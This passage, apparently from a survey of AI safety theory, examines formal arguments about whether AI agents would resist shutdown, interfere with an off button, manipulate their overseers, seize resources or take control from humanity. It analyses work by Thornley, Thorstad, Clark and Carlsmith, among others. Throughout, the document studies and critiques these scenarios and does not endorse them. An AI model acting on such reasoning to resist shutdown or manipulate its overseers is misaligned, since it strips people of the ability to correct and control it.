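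These theorems cover attempts to cause shutdown as well as attempts to prevent it, so they don't prove that most agents will try to survive. An agent that gets only negative rewards, like those in Theorem 8, would satisfy them by trying to get someone to press the button.

### Preferences with gaps

The second and third theorems depend on Completeness. Without it, an agent could prefer more facts to fewer between trajectories of the same length, and have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. These preferences are transitive, but the agent has no preference in any of the 36 pairs. Adding a fact to one trajectory in a pair doesn't create a preference, just as adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg didn't settle the choice between the egg and the wedding album.

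The argument about the 101 facts fails at the same step. The agent can still be patient, preferring 101 facts later to 50 now when both trajectories have the same length. But it is no longer indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down one empty step later. It has a preferential gap between those two options, so its patience doesn't give it a reason to sacrifice anything to delay shutdown.

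The First Theorem doesn't need Completeness, but it predicts interference only when the agent prefers one result to the other. If the agent has a preferential gap between staying on and shutting down, Better Chances implies that it also has no preference between preventing the button press and leaving the button alone. It then has no reason to interfere, but it might still do so, depending on how it chooses when it has no preference. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in gridworlds chose at random between episode lengths, and they collected fewer coins as a result.

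Thornley considers dropping other premises too. An agent that ignored Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button would violate the third premise, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. Even a general aversion to interfering might be too weak if the agent found an unusually good opportunity.

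### Requests to shut down

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises a different objection, first to the informal argument and then to Thornley's use of the theorem. The informal argument usually shows only that surviving helps with one goal, but an agent's other values may outweigh that benefit, as in Thorstad's bank-robbery example. Suppose a machine values finishing a set of proofs at 10 and honoring a request to shut down at 15. Staying on raises its chance of finishing the proofs from 0 to 90 percent, a gain of 9, but the machine loses the 15 it would get from honoring the request. The argument therefore has to cover all of an agent's goals and how it weighs them.

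This objection is weaker against the theorems, because they already include such values in an agent's reward function or preferences. In Thornley's theorems, the machine counts as an agent that prefers shutdown.

Thorstad argues against Thornley that the model leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something it has found than drop it, but it drops it when he asks. Similarly, an AI might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. Thorstad gives two reasons why a request could change the AI's preference.

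The first is that an urgent request to turn a machine off is evidence that something may be wrong. In the example where staying on was worth 10 and shutdown 4, suppose the request convinces the agent that there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth −100 if it carries on. Staying on is then worth −12, so the agent prefers shutdown. The First Theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will try to get the button pressed.

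This works only if the agent cares about avoiding the disaster. If it values only discovering facts, it may learn from the request just that someone is about to press the button. Suppose its estimate of the chance of a press rises from 50 to 95 percent if it does nothing, but stays at 10 percent if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is then worth 4.3 instead of 7, while interfering is still worth 9.4, so the request strengthens the agent's incentive to interfere.

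Thorstad's second reason is that an agent might care about respecting people's wishes. It would then object to blocking the button after a request, which violates the third premise. Thornley's doubts about training such an aversion apply here too, but Thorstad thinks they assume too much, since they matter only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore what people want, even when they warn it of a catastrophe. He accepts that it may be hard to make an AI that always does what we want, but compares it to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it takes the agent's preferences as given.

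### When uncertainty makes an agent defer

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, is a precise version of the idea that a human's decision is evidence. A robot can take some action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to allow the action or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. If the action would be worth U to the human and being off is worth 0, then:

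- acting is worth the average of U
- switching off is worth 0
- waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is higher in each case, if the human always chooses correctly.

The third average can't be lower than either of the others, because the human removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. It is strictly higher if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10:

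| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts | Waits, and the human never errs | Waits, and the human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 60 percent sure it should act does best to wait even for a human who makes some mistakes. At 95 percent, it should wait only if the human errs less than 5 percent of the time. In general, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a human who never errs, so it has no reason to protect the switch.

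The result therefore holds only if the robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, it is uncertain what those preferences are, and it has reasonable beliefs about them. The human must also know enough to decide well, and waiting must do little harm. A robot with some other goal gets no benefit from the human's judgment, however uncertain the robot is.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes one of these conditions by letting the human and the AI each see things that the other can't. Giving either of them more information can then make the AI wait for the human more often or less often. For example, an AI that has privately learned that the action is good has no reason to wait for a human who can't tell whether it is.

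*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this approach with Thornley's. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. The AI can defer to the human, block its own shutdown, or shut itself down. One requirement is that blocking should never be the AI's best choice when the human wants it to shut down.

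### An incentive with no distribution over goals

Most theorems about power require some way to specify which goals are common. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid this by starting from the fact that people can override an AI. Clark claims that the more willing people are to do so, the less the AI can expect to achieve, whatever its goal. Other things equal, the AI would then always be better off if people were less willing to override it.

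Clark attaches several conditions. The goal must require the AI to keep running, with the same goal, for some time. Achieving it must not depend by definition on human welfare. The AI must also treat its goal as *settled*, which means that it doesn't expect an override to teach it anything about its goal or to correct its mistakes. Finally, an override must cost it something on average. If X is what the AI would achieve without overrides, v the chance of an override and L the average loss from one, then it can expect to achieve

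X − vL.

With X = 100 and L = 40, this is 96 when v is 10 percent and 98 when v is 5 percent. The AI does better when v is lower because L is assumed to be positive. The premises therefore contain the conclusion, and Clark acknowledges this, calling the claim "nearly analytic" once its conditions are in place.

Such a claim can still be useful because it shows which assumptions would have to be false for the incentive to disappear. Suppose half of all overrides leave the AI 40 points worse off, but the other half stop a mistake that would have left it 60 points worse off. An override then leaves the AI 10 points better off on average, so it does better when people are more willing to step in. The robot in the off-switch game is in this position when it is 60 percent confident.

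How many AIs meet the conditions again depends on which goals are common. A robot that values only being off doesn't meet them, because its goal doesn't require it to keep running. If nine out of ten robots were like that, Clark's claim would still be true of the tenth. Clark's argument also doesn't cover agents with Thornley's preferential gaps, because it assumes complete preferences. Clark accepts that nobody knows how common settled AIs are.

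We also can't predict what an AI will do from the incentive alone. In the example, halving the chance of an override raises the AI's expected value by 2, so an AI that would lose 3 by doing it will leave people alone. In reply to Gallow's doubts about instrumental convergence, Clark argues that the claim doesn't depend on how desires are distributed, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict behavior.

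Clark's second claim is less obvious. An AI whose goal really is human welfare can't achieve it by getting rid of humanity, but it might still achieve more by manipulating the few people who can override it. Suppose that 1,000 people oversee an AI that serves 10 million people, all equally well off. Even if manipulation destroyed the overseers' welfare, total welfare would fall by only 0.01 percent. If the AI expects their overrides to reduce total welfare by 0.1 percent, and manipulating them would do no other harm, it has a reason to manipulate them.

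That conclusion depends on adding up welfare person by person and on manipulation harming only the overseers. If living under an AI that nobody can control makes all 10 million people 1 percent worse off, manipulation does ten times as much harm as good. Clark's argument is therefore strongest against designers who give an AI a narrow account of welfare, such as pleasure alone, and expect it to leave them in control.

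## From an agent's own power to taking resources from others

When Clark's AI gains control by manipulating its overseers, the overseers lose control. The theorems about keeping options open are only about the agent. They show that in suitable environments, for most goals, the agent does best by keeping more outcomes within reach. Arguments about AI risk usually depend on two further claims, that the agent will gather resources such as energy, money and computing power, and that it will take power away from others.

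A small example shows how these claims come apart. A robot can stay in its camp for good, or cross a river and settle in one of two camps on the far side. It can't come back. There are six ways to assign three different values to the three camps, and crossing is best for four of them. That count is the same however the robot gets across:

| How the robot crosses | Camps open to it on the far side | Its resources | Its neighbor |
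|---|---|---|---|
| Over a bridge | 2 | Unchanged | Can still cross |
| On a raft too small for its spare batteries | 2 | Fewer | Can still cross |
| In the only boat | 2 | One boat more | Stranded |

The theorems depend only on the pattern of states and moves, which is the same in all three versions, so they apply to each. With the raft, the robot keeps its options open by giving up resources. With the boat, it strands its neighbor, but the proof that crossing is best for most goals doesn't depend on that.

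### A model with resources in it

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) addresses the claim about resources directly. It models the world as a finite set of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there, and an action may use up resources, return them or yield new ones. The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores and follows a plan with the highest total. Resources needn't be physical. They can include technologies and whatever the agent needs before it can travel to a distant region.

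In the theorems, an agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that yields something new and uses nothing up, although it may need some resources at the start, which it always returns.

Their second theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to some region. It assumes that:

- the region offers a cheap lunch, which needs only resources that the agent can spare from its plans elsewhere
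- the proceeds arrive in time to support a plan for the other regions that scores higher than any plan the agent could carry out there without them.

Every optimal plan then takes new resources from the region. The proof is short. The region's own score stays the same whatever the agent does to it, so only the scores elsewhere matter, and those are higher with the extra resources. Unlike the theorems about orbits, this one involves no counting and holds for every goal that meets the conditions.

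### Two regions, worked through

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy. Spending one unit of energy flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Suppose there are two regions, Home and Field, with four bits each. Home starts as 0000 and Field as 1111. The agent starts with no energy and gets one point for each 1 in Home at the end. If it leaves Field alone, it must burn two Home bits to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four Field bits, it can flip all four Home bits and score 4. Only plans that burn all four Field bits score 4, so every optimal plan destroys Field.

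The agent doesn't have to be completely indifferent for this to happen. Suppose it also gets some points for each 1 left in Field:

| Field bits burned | 1s in Home at the end | Total if a Field 1 is worth 0 | Total if it is worth 0.25 | Total if it is worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

(Burning one or three bits is never better than burning one fewer.) The agent switches from destroying Field to sparing it when a Field 1 becomes worth half a point. This agrees with the paper's third theorem, which extends the result to any agent that would gain more elsewhere than it could lose in the region. Here the agent gains 2 points in Home and can lose at most four times the value of a Field 1 in Field.

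An agent that cares a great deal about a region may still not preserve what other people like about it. In the last column, the agent spares Field because it already looks the way the agent wants. If Field started as 1010, and a 1 were worth a full point in either region, every optimal plan would burn or flip both of Field's zeros, even if other people wanted Field to stay 1010.

### Indifference and cheap extraction

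The theorem doesn't show how common indifference is. An agent that gives enough weight to people's homes, or to their consent, is outside it.

Cheap extraction matters just as much. Say that people guard Field, and that getting in uses up energy that the agent never recovers. It has to burn Home bits to pay for this:

| Energy lost getting into Field | Best score with a raid | Best score without one |
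|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that cares nothing for others will still leave them alone if they can make a raid use up more resources than it is worth. The theorem covers only the first row, because a "cheap lunch" can't use up any resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which use a lot of energy at first and repay it later, but their formal definition requires each step to return whatever it used.

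The theorem also guarantees only that the agent takes something. If Home had started as 0111, one unit of energy would complete it, and some optimal plans would leave three of Field's four bits untouched. The proof that the agent burns nearly everything in a region it doesn't care about requires at least as many 0s elsewhere as the region has bits, so that the agent has plenty of uses for the energy.

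The model also assumes, less visibly, that the agent acts in every region at every step, so burning Field takes no time away from Home. This affects one of the paper's main arguments. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that more energy elsewhere is no reason to leave Earth's behind, since a machine could take both. They estimate that each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds another 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Their answer is right for their agent because it can act everywhere at once. A machine with a limited number of ships might go to the asteroids first, but this would only delay its interest in Earth, unless resources elsewhere remained a better use of its ships.

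Others had argued that cooperation is itself useful for most goals, so intelligent machines would trade with people instead of robbing them. In the model, an agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force does. Whether force brings in more depends on how well people can resist, which the model barely represents, because each region changes according to a fixed rule that depends only on its state and the agent's action there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can include rivals only by assuming that the agent can predict the results of its actions in the rivals' regions.

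### The conjecture about other agents

In the discussion at the end of their paper, Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around. They presented this as an extrapolation beyond their theorems, and two paragraphs later they wrote that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER disempower others.

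No later work appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. In 2026 Thorstad still described it as a suggestion made without extended argument. It would need to be stated more precisely before anyone could prove it, because an ordinary MDP doesn't separate resources or other agents from the rest of the environment, and "detriment" to other agents could mean a loss of POWER, options or welfare.

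It would also need a condition on the environment, as Turner's blog post *lower stakes alignment scenario* shows. Turner imagines a universe in two halves that can't affect each other, with humanity in one and an AI in the other. The AI's total value is the sum of the value it places on each half. Our half contributes the same amount, say 10, whatever the AI does, so the AI does best by maximizing the value of its own half and has no reason to seek power over us. Its goal might still be badly wrong, and it might fill its half with things we would hate. Turner argues that the danger from seeking power depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its goal.

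### When one agent's power limits another's

People who interact can also all have power at once. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them asked for something else, the others would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty, and so has absolute power in Tarsney's sense.

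The friends' power comes from their willingness to defer, not from their shared taste. If one friend insisted on mushrooms and peppers no matter what, the others would lose all power over the order, although they would still get exactly the pizza they wanted. That loss starts to matter when people also want different things. If one wants anchovies, another wants olives, and neither will give way, any increase in one's chance of deciding reduces the other's. Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous in such cases, meaning that one agent can have more only if another has less. He leaves open when taking power from others is a convergent instrumental goal.

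Near-absolute power is an extreme case of rivalry. If an AI can give any outcome a 95 percent chance whatever anyone else does, nobody else can give a different outcome more than a 5 percent chance unless the AI allows it. If the AI chose to defer to people, they would have the power to get what they asked for, but only while it kept deferring.

In a research project that Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos proved a result about games in which the players divide a fixed total, so one player's gain is always a loss for the others. A player's power in these games is the most that player could win on average, given how the others play. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each secretly pick heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if their picks match, and Ben wins it if they don't.

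| How they play | Most Ann could win | Most Ben could win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pick heads | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ann picks heads 70% of the time, Ben 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Both pick heads half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The theorem is that the players' power always adds up to at least the fixed total, and equals it only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Any power above that total consists of chances to exploit other players' mistakes. Those chances disappear as the players improve, so Stavrianos suggests that power will become scarcer as agents become more capable.

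The theorem is a precise version of the idea that advanced agents end up fighting over resources, but it assumes complete conflict, since the rules give Ann and Ben opposite aims. Stavrianos suspects that if all the players wanted the same thing, each would have as much power as if the others were following orders, as in the pizza case. Most real relationships fall between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

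### Simulations with several agents

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a case between the extremes, in which two agents have unrelated goals. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI, and both moved around a maze of 31 cells. The human agent learned its policies first. The researchers then froze those policies and trained the AI agent against them, because they assumed an AI would learn much faster than a person. They repeated this for many pairs of randomly chosen reward functions and calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions.

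The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative value means that positions with high POWER for one agent tended to have low POWER for the other.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four figures are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. Making the agents block each other's way reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when side by side and so did better to keep apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI agent's POWER was highest when it was close enough to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as γ rose above 0.9.

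The corridor is the best evidence here for the conjecture, because the far-sighted AI agent gained from being able to restrict the human one. The left-hand column is weaker evidence, because when the agents could pass through each other, the AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human agent was, so it had little to gain by confining it. The human agent had less POWER when the AI agent had more choices only because each reward depended on both agents' positions. A human who cared only about their own position would have lost nothing. The human agent also couldn't change its policy once the AI agent arrived, which gave the AI agent a large advantage from the start.

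Later work measures lost influence with versions of empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its future state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models a group in which every agent tries to maximize its own empowerment. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's future state, and the other agents' actions as noise. By the standard formula for a simple noisy channel, a signal of strength 3 with noise of strength 1 gives a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + 3/1) = 1 bit. If a neighbor's activity adds 2 to the noise, the capacity drops to ½ log₂(1 + 3/3) = 0.5 bits. Agents in this model can reduce each other's influence without intending to, but this follows from treating other agents as noise and doesn't show what power-seeking agents will choose to do.

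*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that shares a small gridworld with its user and a bystander. The assistant can move boxes that block people's paths, and it is trained with a reward for increasing the user's empowerment. A bystander's four equally likely moves carry two bits of information if they lead to four different places, but none if the assistant's boxes make them all end in the same place.

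The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for this loss. If the assistant's additional choices that favor the user over the bystander make the bystander lose at least 3 units in total, and its other actions gain the bystander at most 2, the bystander loses overall. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, so the frequencies are more informative.

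The assistant in this experiment was increasing another agent's options, not its own, so the experiment doesn't test the conjecture. It does show that a machine trying only to help one party can reduce another's influence as a side effect. The results varied widely depending on what the assistant was trying to maximize, even in identical layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

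### From avoiding shutdown to controlling humanity

Trapping a bystander is a much smaller harm than permanently taking away humanity's control of its future. Thorstad examines Carlsmith's six-step argument for that larger outcome. The steps are that powerful AI agents will become feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, that misaligned agents will be much easier to build than aligned ones, that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that this loss will be a catastrophe.

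Thorstad argues that the step about seeking power needs a stronger claim than Goal Realization or even Goal Pursuit. This claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that many kinds of intelligent agent would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. It differs from Goal Pursuit in degree. Most people want some money or power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't want to.

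He accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". Their results support the claim that an AI will resist being switched off. Carlsmith uses that claim at a later step in his argument, where power-seeking grows out of control, to answer the objection that people could just turn the AI off. The claim doesn't show that the AI would seek control over people in the first place.

The charge is fair as far as the theorems go, but avoiding shutdown and taking power are not entirely separate. Control of an off switch is rivalrous, because a machine that can always stop people from using the switch has taken that power from them. The machine may then have reason to go further, since people could cut off its electricity or build another switch. Thorstad considers this route from keeping options open to seizing resources and makes two objections. Removing people might close off some options, as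 Gallow points out, and an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

Whether the machine gains from a takeover also depends on how secure it already is. If it has a 99 percent chance of staying on, a takeover can add at most one percentage point, and one with a 5 percent chance of getting it destroyed would make it less secure. If its chance of staying on is only 50 percent, the same takeover could raise that chance to as much as 95 percent. The theorems about shutdown don't give the machine's current chance of staying on or the risk that a takeover would get it destroyed.

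Carlsmith argues more directly for expecting machines to seek power. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith writes that power is, "almost by definition", "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives". A machine that pursues a problematic objective will therefore generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power.

Part of this is a matter of definition. As with Tarsney's inclusion, extra options can't make an agent's best plan worse if acquiring them involves no losses. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that acquiring resources can take time, change the environment and provoke a response. If an agent's best plan is worth 8 and a new option would allow one worth 12, acquiring the option is worthwhile only if doing so reduces the value by less than 4. The phrase "other things equal" excludes all such losses. Carlsmith's claim establishes that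 an incentive exists, but Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires one large enough to outweigh these losses and whatever else the machine values.

Tarsney replies to doubts about how strong the tendency is by pointing out that precise probabilities may not matter much. A 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is sensible when the outcome could be a catastrophe, so critics can't dismiss the risk just by showing that most agents might not seek power.

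The 50 percent concerns only whether an agent would prefer having more options. Such an agent might not try to take them from people, and it might fail if it did. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all such agents would prefer more power, that a tenth of those would try to take it from humanity, and that a fifth of the attempts would succeed. The chance of disaster would then be 1 percent. Many people would find even that unacceptable, but the theorems about options bear only on the first of the three numbers, and only if the agents' goals are close to random. Tarsney says the most useful thing to calculate would be how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He adds that this calculation needs well-founded assumptions about where the agent's goals come from and what it would be risking.
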